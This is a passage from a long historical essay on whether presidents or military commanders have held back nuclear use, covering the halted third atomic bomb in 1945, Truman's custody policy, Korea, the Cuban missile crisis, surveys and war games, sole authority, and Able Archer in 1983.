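Marshall's note concerned releasing the bomb over Japan and did not mention moving it. According to a reader's comment on *The third atomic bomb* (2009), a post on the military history blog Airminded, the third bomb's outer assembly was already on Tinian and only the plutonium core was missing. If the core had arrived, the force on Tinian would have had a complete weapon and lacked only the president's consent. Somebody therefore had to decide separately whether to ship the core.

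Groves said that he stopped the third bomb. *Gen. Marshall and Gen. Groves, August 1945* (George C. Marshall Foundation, 2023) gives his account. When he handed Marshall the memo, he recommended delaying the shipment to give the Japanese government time to surrender, and the two men agreed orally to wait until noon on 13 August. When noon came with no word from Japan, Groves tried and failed to reach Stimson and then Marshall. He spoke to General Handy, Marshall's deputy, and neither felt he had the authority to delay further. Groves then asked Handy to tell Marshall that he "was exceeding my instructions" and would ship no material for a third bomb until he could see Marshall in person. Groves added that Marshall told him some days later how glad he was.

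If this is accurate, Groves was a commander who chose to hold back, stretching his authority to cause a delay even though a bomb was ready and the agreed deadline had passed.

There are several reasons to doubt Groves's account. He must have written it at least some days after 13 August, since it includes Marshall's thanks, for which we have only Groves's word. Marshall's calendar does support one detail. He was at the White House that morning for an awards ceremony, so he could have been hard to reach. But the Foundation's director of library and archives, who checked the calendar, still thought there must be more to the story, because nobody would forget such an important conversation.

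The dates are a bigger problem. According to Wellerstein, Groves telephoned Oppenheimer on 11 August to tell him not to ship the core. Another reader of Airminded quotes a letter, printed in Robert Norris's biography of Groves, from Groves to General Thomas Farrell, his deputy in the Pacific. Groves wrote that he had spoken to Marshall on the morning of the 11th and that they had decided to send no more material until "the question of the Japanese surrender was decided". That hold had no noon deadline. If it was in force on 13 August, Groves was following his instructions that day rather than exceeding them.

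The two versions are hard to reconcile. Both could be right if the hold of the 11th was the oral agreement and it expired at noon on the 13th, but the letter, at least as the reader quotes it, makes that unlikely. The letter deserves more weight than the later story, although a blog comment is a poor source for its text.

The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted in Infospigot's *1945 Again*, gives a simpler sequence. Marshall told Groves that the president wanted no more atomic bombing without his express order, Groves decided to hold up the shipment, and Marshall agreed. This fits the telephone call of the 11th. In this version Groves made a real but modest decision, since there was little point in rushing a core to Tinian if nobody there could use it.

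Wellerstein is harsher on Groves, writing that he later tried to take credit for the halt. According to Wellerstein, records from the time show Groves doing everything he could to get the next bomb ready quickly, as one of a group of generals pressing for its use. This is convincing for 10 August, when Groves had sped up production and was asking for new targets. Even in the call of the 11th, by Wellerstein's account, Oppenheimer offered to report progress on a composite bomb that would use both plutonium and uranium and greatly increase output. Less than two weeks earlier, in *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, Groves (1945) had preferred to postpone that change until he knew what the existing bombs could do.

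But Groves could prepare a bomb and still hold back its shipment. An officer who expected the president to say yes would have reason to keep the factories running while he waited. The records undermine Groves's portrayal of himself as the man who stopped the bombing against his instructions, but not the simpler claim that he kept the core in New Mexico, which Wellerstein's own chronology supports.

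### 13 August: one at a time, or all together

By the 13th the Americans had told Tokyo that the emperor's authority would be subject to the Allied supreme commander, and had received no answer. That day they resumed conventional air raids, which killed thousands more people before the surrender. Army intelligence had warned on the 12th that Japan might drag out the talks or fight on, and that atomic bombs would have no decisive effect in the next 30 days.

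Stimson now suggested that shipments of nuclear material should perhaps resume. This is further evidence that they were already on hold before the noon deadline in Groves's story. It also shows that Stimson, who had saved Kyoto, was not trying to prevent a third attack.

At 1:25 that afternoon General John Hull, who planned Army operations, spoke by telephone with Colonel L. E. Seeman, an assistant to Groves, about the supply of bombs. Wellerstein (2012) prints long extracts from the transcript in *The Third Shot and Beyond (1945)*. Seeman said that one bomb was ready to ship and "waiting on order now". He said Hull could count on about three a month after that, and perhaps seven by the end of October.

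Hull wanted to know whether the air force should drop each bomb as it arrived or save them and "pour them all on" within a short period. He leaned towards saving them for the invasion planned for November. Bombs dropped a day or more before a landing could destroy a division of Japanese troops or a road junction behind the beach. Seeman agreed that this was the better use, but warned that American troops would have to stay about six miles away, that the aim might be off by more than 500 feet, and that a bomb dropped in front of soldiers who were already landing might fail to explode. He thought specialists could measure the danger on the ground within 48 hours.

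Hull also said it would have been a good day to drop another bomb, but that they didn't have one ready. He thought the Japanese would make up their minds within ten days, so the next bomb would come too late to frighten them into surrender. He asked whether the Army should "lay off a while, and then group them one, two, three". Such a pause would have spared cities for some weeks, but only so that the Army could use more bombs at once.

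The transcript is good evidence that the planners did not think two bombs had been enough. It is not evidence that they disobeyed Marshall, because he had restricted the use of the bomb, not planning for it. Marshall was wondering whether to use the bombs as they came or collect them for the invasion, in which case the total might have been about a dozen. In the George C. Marshall Foundation's *Published 1954 Interview with Marshall* (1954), he said that the Army had planned to use atomic bombs in the invasion. So Marshall, who wrote the note of 10 August, was not opposed to further atomic attacks, but he wanted Truman to decide on them.

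### 14 August: "no alternative"

The next day Spaatz asked with "utmost urgency" for the third bomb to be sent to Tinian for use on Tokyo. Washington told him that the decision was still pending, and told Groves to expect it on the 15th. But the target may already have been chosen. Warbird Forum's *Cowboy* describes, from memory, a reply in Spaatz's papers saying that it was Sapporo, in the far north. If anyone had settled on a target, not everyone involved seems to have known.

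Around midday Truman told John Balfour, the minister at the British embassy, that he had "no alternative" left except an atomic attack on Tokyo. He said this "sadly", according to the telegram Balfour sent to London that day, which is quoted in Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive. The Japanese surrender reached Washington a few hours later.

Balfour had little reason to distort the remark, and he sent it before he knew how the day would end. The remark is the best evidence that Truman meant the halt of 10 August as a pause. Four days after calling the thought of another 100,000 deaths too horrible, Truman was preparing to accept them, in a far larger city than Kokura or Niigata. But he had not ordered another atomic attack, and he could have changed his mind again overnight.

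Truman may not even have known what he could order. According to Unredacted, no bomb would have been available for another week. By Airminded's reading, Seeman promised one for 19 August, while Wellerstein's 2012 post gives the 23rd. Any of these dates would have left Truman several more days to cancel the attack.

### The president, the commanders or the calendar

The case that Truman stopped the third bomb rests on Wallace's diary, supported by Marshall's note. Together they make it very likely that he ordered a halt on 10 August and that the Army obeyed. A standing order was in force, and he had the authority to suspend it and did. That is restraint, even though he was close to lifting the halt on 14 August.

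The commanders have a weaker claim. On the 10th Groves, Spaatz and LeMay were working towards another attack, and no record from those five days shows any of them arguing against one. Marshall would deserve more credit if he wrote his note before he heard from Truman. Groves kept the core in the United States, whether or not Marshall prompted him, and this would have delayed an attack even if Truman had approved one. Another reader of Airminded, citing the project's files, says the courier was already signing for the core when Groves telephoned to stop the shipment. If so, the hold on shipments was the only act of restraint that physically interrupted the preparations.

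Timing alone explains why no third bomb was dropped, whatever the president and the commanders decided. Even if Marshall had filed the memo without comment and Groves had shipped the core on 12 August, the bomb would have been ready on the 17th or 18th at the earliest, and Japan surrendered on the 14th. No bomb was available to drop during the halt, so the halt did not save a city.

The people involved could not know this. On 13 August the Japanese cabinet was still deadlocked, with the army minister insisting that Japan had some power left to fight, and junior officers were plotting a coup to prevent a surrender. If the war had gone on for another week, crews following the July order would have dropped the third bomb on Kokura or Niigata on the first clear day. Under the new rule, Truman would have had to decide whether to use it. He had told Balfour that he expected to do so, so the halt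 might have delayed the bomb by only a few days, though in the end that was long enough for Japan to surrender.

### Consent for each bomb

The lasting effect of 10 August was to reverse the default. Under the July order, the next bomb would be dropped as soon as the staff had assembled it and the sky was clear, unless Washington intervened. To prevent that, someone had to know that a bomb was coming, object to it and get word to the Pacific in time. After Marshall's note, anyone who wanted to use a bomb had to get Truman's approval first, and each further bomb needed its own approval.

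Groves's story shows the difference well, even if he embellished it. He and Handy thought they needed permission to delay. With Stimson and Marshall out of reach, under the agreed plan the core would have gone to Tinian by default. Groves says he reversed this by deciding not to ship the core unless he heard from Marshall. An unreachable superior would then hold up the attack instead of letting it go forward.

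The change applied only to atomic bombs. It did not restrict conventional raids or slow bomb production or the choice of targets. Truman now had to decide each time whether to use an atomic bomb, but he needed no one else's agreement and could still approve every use that the July order had authorized in advance.

The order was also informal. *The President and the Bomb* traces the American rule of presidential authority to this order rather than to the bombing of Hiroshima, and shows how long the rule took to become policy. Early in 1946 General Hoyt Vandenberg, who was planning a new atomic strike force, wrote that decisions on timing and targets would come from a very high level, "probably" the president. Civilian custody of the weapons then made the question less urgent. In May 1948 the secretary of the Army, Kenneth Royall, still had to ask who could authorise the use of the bomb, and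 he mentioned that the Joint Chiefs of Staff might possibly do so on their own initiative. The National Security Council did not put in writing that the decision belonged to the president until September 1948.

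## The case that political leaders hold back

Between early 1947 and the spring of 1951, the American armed forces could not have dropped an atomic bomb because President Truman would not let them have a complete one. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that kept the bombs, could hand them over only on his order. Truman's earlier halt to the bombing of Japan had lasted only four days, but he kept this custody policy for more than four years, against the wishes of his secretary of defense.

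The case that political leaders hold back rests mainly on that policy, the Korean War and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. In each, a president had the authority and means to use force, and some people around him wanted him to go further than he did.

### The custody dispute

The main confrontation came on 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin. Wellerstein (2025) reconstructs it from the diary of David Lilienthal, the AEC's chairman. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, asked Truman for the entire stockpile. He argued that divided control risked confusion and delay in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon regularly before they had to use it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force supported him.

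At the meeting, Stuart Symington, the Air Force secretary, compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after its salesmen hear customers' complaints. Truman answered that "this isn't a military weapon" and that it was used "to wipe out women and children and unarmed people". Royall, the Army secretary, objected that 98 percent of the money for atomic energy went into weapons, which made no sense if the country wasn't going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that he had turned Forrestal down.

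Lilienthal took part in the dispute and his side won, so he may have been unkind to the losers. His diary also weakens the case for crediting civilians as such with restraint, because Forrestal, Royall and Symington were all civilians. They were responsible for the readiness of the armed forces, whereas Truman would have had to give the order. That difference in their jobs seems to have mattered more than whether they were civilians or soldiers.

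The written rule of September 1948, known as NSC-30, was a limited victory for Truman because it gave him the sole right to decide whether to use atomic weapons but no policy that favoured restraint. The National Security Council's *United States Policy on Atomic Warfare* also said that the armed forces must be ready to use atomic weapons promptly and must plan to do so. It advised against deciding in advance whether to use the bomb, and said the Soviet Union should never have the slightest reason to suspect that Americans might hesitate. A few days later, Wellerstein writes, Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but that nobody need doubt he would make it if necessary.

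### Korea

The first war under the custody policy began in June 1950, when North Korea invaded the South. By the end of July the invaders had driven the American and South Korean forces into a corner around the port of Pusan. General Douglas MacArthur, the American commander, had told visiting service chiefs that he thought atomic bombs could be used to seal off any Chinese army that joined the war. Truman let ten bombers leave for Guam with bomb parts, but he kept the nuclear cores in the United States.

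In late November, with Chinese troops now fighting, Truman told reporters that the commander in the field would have charge of the weapons. His staff quickly issued a correction saying that, "by law", only the president could authorise the use of the bomb, and that he had not done so. The President and the Bomb points out that no such law existed. The following week Truman told Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, that he hoped never to have to use the bomb and wished to keep him informed. This was much less than the veto Britain had held during the war.

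Truman released nine complete weapons to the military in the spring of 1951, for storage on Guam, and never released more. That April he also decided to dismiss MacArthur. He wrote in his diary, transcribed by the Truman Library, that MacArthur had been "positive" China would stay out of the war. He also wrote that his four senior advisers, two of them generals, unanimously wanted MacArthur gone. The fighting lasted two more years. More than 30,000 Americans died in the war, and no president used the bomb to shorten it.

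Moral and political worries reached the people deciding. Unredacted's *Seven Decades After Hiroshima, Is There Still a Nuclear Taboo?* (2015) quotes a memo from John Emmerson, a State Department planning adviser, who warned of a "revulsion of feeling" across Asia if the next atomic bomb also fell on Asians. But Truman had practical reasons to hold back too. A Pentagon staff paper of July 1950 concluded that the bombs were worth more as an unused deterrent than as weapons on the remote Korean peninsula. State Department planners would have accepted their use only if China or the Soviet Union entered the war and the bombs promised decisive success. After China entered, only the second condition still counted against using the bomb.

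It is also unclear whether the bomb would have been used if Truman had not held back. MacArthur was interested in using it, but in 1950 the Joint Chiefs mostly wanted bombers nearby as a warning to China. The pressure Truman resisted over Korea was much less concerted than the pressure he had resisted over custody of the bomb.

His successor was less reluctant. In February 1953 John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council that they should "break down this false distinction" between atomic and other weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling, who recounts this in his Nobel lecture (*Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*), thinks we can only speculate about whether Eisenhower would have used the bomb if the Korean War had continued for many more months. The two sides signed a truce in July 1953, and, as in August 1945, the fighting ended before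 the president's restraint was tested further.

### Kennedy and the Joint Chiefs

President Kennedy faced far stronger pressure in October 1962, after a spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. At first he was inclined to bomb them. By 19 October he was leaning towards a naval blockade, but the Joint Chiefs pressed him for a surprise air attack. Curtis LeMay, now the Air Force chief of staff, told him that a blockade was almost as bad as the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Kennedy announced the blockade three days later.

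The harder test came on 27 October, when a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy and his advisers had agreed to attack the battery responsible if this happened, but he put the attack off. The chiefs also recommended a large air strike within two days, followed by an invasion, and he put that off too. The next day the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade Cuba and a private assurance about American missiles in Turkey.

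Kennedy had full authority, the threat was real, and the forces were ready. If he had accepted the chiefs' advice, an attack would almost certainly have followed. The chiefs were proposing a conventional attack, so Kennedy was refusing a step that might have led to the use of nuclear weapons, not refusing to use them. Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons that the Americans didn't know about, and an invasion force would have landed within range of them.

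Kennedy shares the credit with Khrushchev, another political leader, who also backed down. The general who would have led the air strike helped too, by telling Kennedy on 21 October that he could not promise to destroy every missile. Kennedy also had almost a week to think in secret before he announced anything. If he had needed to choose on the first day, he might well have ordered the strike.

### Why a leader might hold back

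Kennedy's argument with the chiefs on 19 October suggests why leaders might be more cautious than commanders. The chiefs were answerable for removing the missiles. Kennedy expected an attack on Cuba to bring a Soviet move against Berlin, which he could not defend without nuclear weapons, and he would have to answer for that too. A president also hears about consequences outside a target planner's work, such as the effect on Asian opinion that Emmerson warned about. He may also fear setting a precedent that other governments could follow.

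Truman's restraint may have a more personal explanation. *The Burden of the Bomb*, Lauder's review of Wellerstein's book, closes with a quotation that describes Truman gathering power over the weapons "in something like atonement" for having used them. If his caution came from guilt over Hiroshima and Nagasaki rather than from the office, later presidents would inherit his authority without the guilt.

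In a broader account, *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) argues that after 1945 a taboo developed against using nuclear weapons first. She defines the taboo as the belief that using them is wrong, as distinct from the fact that nobody has done it. The taboo makes no exception for small-scale use, because any use would put everyone in a new and frightening world. Her evidence comes from how people talk about the weapons, treaties that restrict them, and military plans that came to rely on them less.

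Realists, who explain what states do by power and interest, doubt that a rule against using nuclear weapons adds anything to ordinary prudence. In their view, leaders avoid using these weapons because they fear retaliation or have better options. Other scholars accept that there is a rule but think it exists because it is convenient. If two enemies want to keep a war limited, "no nuclear weapons" is a much easier line for both to recognise than an agreed maximum size of bomb.

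Tannenwald replies that the line was not obvious at the time. In the 1950s Dulles and Admiral Arthur Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, expected nuclear weapons to become ordinary weapons. The American government resisted efforts to ban their use, while protest movements, non-nuclear states and the United Nations pushed for restrictions. She adds that the superpower stalemate became a factor only in the 1960s, when a tentative taboo already existed.

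Dulles's complaint in February 1953 is evidence that people felt an inhibition about using the bomb, since he would not have needed to break down a distinction that nobody felt. But it also shows that one of the most senior political leaders in the country wanted to be rid of the inhibition. Part of the credit for presidential restraint goes to people outside the chain of command, who made using the bomb more politically damaging, if Tannenwald is right, or to the Soviet arsenal, if the realists are. In either case, a president still had to weigh a risk that others had created.

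### What officials did in war games

Presidents rarely explain fully why they didn't do something, so researchers have looked for people in similar positions who had to explain themselves. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) uses declassified records of 26 American war games, held between 1958 and 1972, in which senior civilian and military officials played through invented crises. The players generally decided against nuclear attacks and discussed their reasons afterwards.

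Pauly sorted those reasons into five kinds. Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, reports that fear of retaliation or escalation came up in twelve games, doubts about military usefulness in nine, worry about reputation in eight, ethics in three and precedent in one. Fear of retaliation or escalation was the only reason given in five games, and doubts about military usefulness in one. The other three kinds appeared only alongside other reasons, so the records can't establish that any of them would have been enough alone.

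The shortage of moral talk is slightly weaker evidence against a taboo shared by most policymakers than Ludvik suggests. By Tannenwald's account, people take a mature taboo for granted, so players might not mention it. Players who worried about reputation also assumed that other people would condemn a nuclear attack, which is roughly what Tannenwald would expect. Precedent came up only once, which is stronger evidence against the idea that leaders hold back because they fear setting an example.

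The players resembled leaders more closely than any other group that researchers have studied. Some of them advised presidents in real crises, and during the Cuban crisis John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, remarked on how realistic the recent games had been. But the players knew that nobody would die. Ludvik also questions about a quarter of Pauly's coding decisions and notes that some scenarios may have given the players little reason to consider nuclear weapons. The second criticism does not apply to at least one game, DETEX, whose designers made small nuclear weapons as attractive and as safe to use as they could. Its players still saw no way that nuclear bombing would deter further attacks.

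The games are also limited as evidence of who holds back, because officers and civilians played together. After a game in 1972, the participants reported that none of them, "military and civilian alike", had seen any real role for nuclear weapons in the limited fighting they faced. That supports restraint among senior people generally, but it doesn't show that politicians are more restrained than officers. Not all civilians were cautious. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of early games at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, the mathematicians there were quick to launch nuclear weapons while the social scientists held back.

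### What the public would accept

If leaders hold back because they fear political consequences, it matters whether voters would punish them for using atomic weapons. George Allen (1948) warned in *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Public Affairs* that the public might instead force a reluctant president to use them, because it would not accept American deaths that a shorter war could prevent.

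Seventy years later, Sagan and Valentino tested something close to Allen's fear in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. They asked Americans to imagine a choice like that of 1945, in which the United States could fight on against Iran and lose 20,000 soldiers or end the war with a nuclear strike on a city. According to Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible*, about 56 percent preferred the strike when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and about 48 percent when it would kill two million. In both versions, around 59 percent would have approved if the president had ordered it. Respondents found it easier to approve of a president's decision than to choose the strike themselves, and the gap was wider for the deadlier strike.

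For *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), Slovic and colleagues recruited 2,957 American adults online in September and October 2024, with about equal numbers of men and women and of Democrats and Republicans. Each person read a news story about the war and chose between fighting on and a nuclear strike. Some read that 100 Americans would die if the fighting continued and others that as many as 40,000 would, while one group read only about political tension at home.

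Support for a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians rose from about 14 percent when the story did not mention American deaths to 50 percent when it predicted 40,000 of them. Support for a strike that would kill two million civilians rose from about 15 to 36 percent. Even to save 100 soldiers, more than a fifth of respondents chose a nuclear strike. Still, around 70 percent of all choices were for the ground war, and even with 40,000 soldiers at risk, support for a nuclear strike stayed below the 56 percent that Sagan and Valentino had found. The steady rise with American losses is more informative than the precise percentages, which depend on the sample and the wording and so are a poor guide to what the country would do.

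The researchers then offered everyone both strikes alongside the ground war. Among people who had first considered only the strike on two million, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. Most of those supporters chose the smaller strike, and 169 people who had rejected nuclear use switched to it. One called it "kind of like a bargain". A milder option can therefore win over people who had refused. Among people who had started with the smaller strike, adding the larger one barely changed total support, so a worse alternative does not always make a nuclear strike more attractive.

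The main objection to using these respondents as stand-ins for presidents is that none of them would ever have to give the order. In the 1960s, Stanford undergraduates played games similar to Pauly's and were much less cautious than the officials. Logan (2025), in *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons*, suggests that the public differs from security professionals because most people know little about nuclear weapons and rarely think about them.

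But leaders do listen to voters. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Smetana, Sukin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on British parliamentarians and on government employees in Britain and the United States. Participants who heard that the public favoured a nuclear response to an Iranian chemical attack were more willing to endorse one. When the scenario was retaliation for a North Korean nuclear strike, public opinion affected only the British officials' views, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* (2025).

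This weakens one part of the proposed mechanism. A president whose soldiers are dying may suffer more politically for holding back than for using the bomb. It also makes Truman's restraint in Korea more impressive, since he accepted heavy losses when most respondents in Sagan and Valentino's survey would have approved a nuclear strike to avoid them.

### Fifteen minutes to decide

War games and surveys give people time to think and do not put them under attack. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation, *The Nuclear Biscuit*, to see how people decide under time pressure and simulated attack. The participant plays a president who learns that missiles are apparently on their way to the United States. According to IFSH's *15 Minutes to Save the World*, the president has 15 minutes to decide, and the retaliatory options would kill between 5 and 45 million people.

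Weiner and Kütt collected their data from Princeton students and Washington policy professionals between September and December 2021, according to the Program on Science and Global Security, the Princeton group that supported the work. They ran one experiment and two sets of controlled observations. In a Guardian report republished as ISPR's *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that the great majority of participants up to then had picked one of the three options they were given. Most chose an escalatory one, and "only very few decided not to respond".

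That description was interim and gave no percentages. The Program on Science and Global Security later said the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide rationally under an incoming strike. The policy professionals resemble a president's staff more than the students do, but neither group had a president's experience, and a headset can't reproduce the knowledge that the deaths will be real. That knowledge might make a president more careful or more likely to panic.

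The list of options may explain part of the result. Scientific American reports that in a separate test by Weiner, people chose restraint more often when the list included "don't launch", and that the increase came partly from people who would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths. These people seem to have wanted to hold back but not thought to ask for an option they weren't given. Advisers could easily fix this by always presenting "don't launch" as prominently as the strikes.

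The simulation and Pauly's games can be reconciled because they put people in different situations. Pauly's officials argued in groups, usually about whether to be the first to use nuclear weapons. Weiner and Kütt's participants decided alone, within minutes, believing that a nuclear attack had begun. Nearly all the historical evidence that presidents hold back, including Truman in Korea and Kennedy over Cuba, comes from the first kind of situation. It is of little use for predicting what a president would do with a warning of attack and ten minutes to decide.

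### When the leader is the danger

President Eisenhower undid much of what Truman had built. He had once remarked that nuclear weapons could be used just as one would use a bullet, and under him the armed forces gained custody of the bombs. By January 1961, according to figures cited in The President and the Bomb, the stockpile had passed 18,000 weapons and the military held about 90 percent of them. New designs with the core sealed inside made separate civilian custody impractical, and fear of a surprise attack made it seem dangerous. Eisenhower also approved the predelegation of 1956 and 1959.

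Eisenhower's defenders can answer that he set the conditions himself and that his commanders' authority still came from him. He was also more careful than his language suggested in crises he handled personally. In 1958, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan, the Joint Chiefs expected to need nuclear strikes on Chinese bases, but Eisenhower insisted on planning to fight with conventional weapons first. This is a good defence of Eisenhower as a decision-maker, but it doesn't support the claim that political leaders are the safeguard, because his instructions could have left restraint to a commander in the worst hour of a crisis.

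President Nixon's nuclear alert of October 1969 is a more serious problem for the view that political leaders hold back. He secretly ordered nuclear forces around the world to a higher state of readiness, and B-52 bombers flew patrols over the Arctic. He hoped that Soviet leaders would think him capable of something rash over Vietnam and press their North Vietnamese allies to make concessions. Most of the commanders who carried out the alert didn't know its purpose. There is no clear sign that it changed Soviet policy.

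Nixon did not order a strike, and that autumn he also dropped a planned escalation against North Vietnam. He later complained that protests at home had undercut his threats, which is some evidence that political opposition restrains presidents. But during the alert, the president was the one adding to the danger. He wanted to look unrestrained, and an accident or a Soviet misreading could have turned the alert into a real crisis.

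The rule of sole authority makes this problem hard to contain. Truman wanted the decision for himself so that nobody else could use the bomb, but the same rule lets a less careful successor use it without anyone's agreement. In the 2019 paper on nuclear decision-making, Wellerstein gives the main arguments for keeping one person in charge. A group might be too slow when missiles are in the air. An enemy might also doubt that the group would retaliate, or might try to kill one of the people whose consent was needed. Like Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, Wellerstein worries less that a president will suddenly go mad than that one will show bad judgment in a crisis, perhaps urged on by belligerent advisers.

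The argument from speed applies only when an attack is incoming. A president considering first use of nuclear weapons usually has hours or days, as Truman and Kennedy did, which is enough time to get a second person's consent. NTI's *Risky Business*, a discussion of the survey research, includes the judgment that sole authority brings "little benefit" in such cases. Slovic and colleagues go further and recommend that no single person hold the authority, and that time be set aside for dissent even in an acute crisis. That time would be hard to guarantee with missiles 15 minutes away. A rule limited to first use would avoid this problem and still cover Korea, Cuba and most other occasions when presidents have considered using nuclear weapons.

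If the second signer can only block a strike, requiring a second signature would add a safeguard against a reckless president and leave a careful one free to hold back, but it might also weaken threats that allies rely on. Defenders of the present system can also point out that fourteen people have held the authority since 1945 and none has used a nuclear weapon since Nagasaki. Fourteen is a small sample, though, from which to predict what the next president will do. McDermott (2026), a political scientist who studies the psychology of leaders, allows that the assumption of rational leaders may be "mostly accurate most of the time", but a single exception could be enough to cause a nuclear strike. Because nobody has a formal veto, stopping that president would take an officer willing to disobey.

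## The case that commanders hold back

A president cannot launch a nuclear weapon alone. Feaver told senators in November 2017 that a president can only give an authenticated order, and that a launch then depends on people at every level down to the missile silo carrying it out. The hearing record, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), is a rare public account of what a senior officer might do if an order looked wrong.

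Commanders are well placed to object. They know what the forces can do and what the weapons would hit, they have lawyers to advise them, and they can speak directly to the secretary of defense or the president. In 1962 a general warned Kennedy that an air strike might miss some of the missiles in Cuba.

Commanders can also slow an order down without disobeying it. Brian McKeon, a former senior Pentagon official, told the senators about a commander who expected a doubtful order unrelated to nuclear weapons and began questioning the Pentagon's lawyers months in advance. McKeon did not name the officer or say what became of the order. This kind of resistance leaves few public traces, so commanders may have held back far more often than anyone can show.

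### General Perroots and Able Archer

The best-documented case comes from November 1983, during Able Archer, a yearly exercise in which NATO headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. NATO was about to base new American missiles in Europe, and some Soviet leaders feared a surprise attack. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, had been looking for signs of one since 1981. The 1983 exercise used new message formats and simulated a climb from normal readiness to general alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

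General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, described what happened in a January 1989 memo, which the State Department later printed in an *Editorial Note* to its official history of the period. On the morning of 5 November he read an intercept report that Soviet fighter-bomber divisions in East Germany had gone on heightened alert three days earlier. Each regiment was to arm one squadron and keep it at 30 minutes' readiness. If the order covered the whole Soviet force there, at least 108 aircraft were on alert. According to a follow-up report, one squadron had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of an unexpected weight problem. Perroots's analysts took this to mean that the squadron was loading weapons it had never carried before.

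Perroots told his commander, General Billy Minter, that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise. Minter asked whether to raise the readiness of the real force. Perroots said they should watch carefully but did not have enough evidence to justify raising it. Minter left the alert level unchanged, and several days later the Soviet units returned to normal.

In December Perroots received a fuller report. The Soviet air army in Poland had also gone on alert, with "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons". He wrote that the two reports together were much more ominous, and that he was unsure what he would have advised if he had known all this on 5 November.

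His memo led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review the episode. The board read hundreds of documents, held more than 75 interviews and reported in February 1990. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) published the report after a 12-year effort to have it released. The board concluded that the United States might have unintentionally put its relations with the Soviet Union on a "hair trigger", and that some Soviet forces appeared to have been preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike. It credited the American officers with reducing the danger by doing nothing. But it called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told the officers in Europe what a change in Soviet behaviour might mean.

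Perroots gave advice, but the authority to raise the alert belonged to Minter, as two intelligence officials pointed out in a reply to the memo. The *Editorial Note* prints that reply too. Jones and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that Perroots made the decision himself. Minter deserves much of the credit for asking for Perroots's advice and taking it. Neither man was resisting an order. They declined to prepare aircraft, which is at least one step short of using them.

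It is hard to say what would have followed if they had armed their aircraft. Perroots had learned from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who defected in 1985, that analysts in Moscow expected a Western attack to begin from the alert stage that NATO was simulating that week. Real preparations at American bases would have matched what those analysts were looking for. But Gordievsky had never believed in the threat himself, and thought the scare might be a ploy in Soviet internal politics. Two American intelligence estimates in 1984 found that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. The board objected that those estimates were stated too confidently, though it had later information that their writers lacked. The intelligence officials who answered Perroots noted that no other Soviet strategic forces had gone on a similar alert. Perroots wrote that he did not know how close the two sides had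 come to war, or whether war had been possible at all.

So there is good evidence of the Soviet alert, but not of a danger of war. The evidence has also become harder to consult. According to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group that collects declassified documents, the courts let the CIA withhold the original memo, and the State Department then removed the 15 pages containing it from its published history without public notice. The group has published copies.

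The case is awkward for admirers of commanders, since Perroots seems to have been right partly because he knew so little. According to the intelligence officials, Perroots believed he had made a correct judgment for the wrong reasons, and he worried that another officer in his position might recommend an alert, even with better intelligence. A complete and accurate report of what the Soviet air forces were doing would have made an alert look more sensible. Perroots needed to know *why* they were doing it, and the analysts in Washington who might have told him mostly dismissed the idea that Soviet leaders were afraid.

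Perroots and the intelligence officials also disagree about how much warning he had. He wrote that the formal warning system did not register the alert, except for one indicator that changed about 9 November. The officials wrote that he had advised against raising readiness despite evidence from his own warning system. If they are right, he overrode a warning, which is a stronger example of judgment than waiting for a warning that did not come.

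### The duty to refuse

Perroots never had to decide whether to obey. *Statement of General C. Robert Kehler* (Kehler, 2017), written evidence to the Senate, sets out the legal rule for officers who face that decision. Members of the armed forces must follow legal orders from the proper authority, and must question and ultimately refuse illegal ones. Nuclear orders have to meet the same tests as any others under the law of war. An attack must be necessary for a military purpose, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause harm to civilians out of proportion to the military gain.

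Refusal is safest when an order is "manifestly unlawful", meaning any ordinary person would see that it is criminal. Senator Marco Rubio gave the example of an order to enter a village of civilians and kill everyone. Few nuclear orders would be that clearly unlawful. Lawyers have reviewed the prepared options, so a president's order to use one starts with a strong presumption of legality.

At the hearing, Kehler agreed that as head of STRATCOM he would have refused an illegal order from the president. Senator Ron Johnson then asked about an order that arrived without the usual consultation. Kehler said the lack of consultation would not by itself make the order illegal, but that he would have raised a question and said, "I am not ready to proceed." When Johnson asked what would happen then, Kehler replied, "I do not know exactly."

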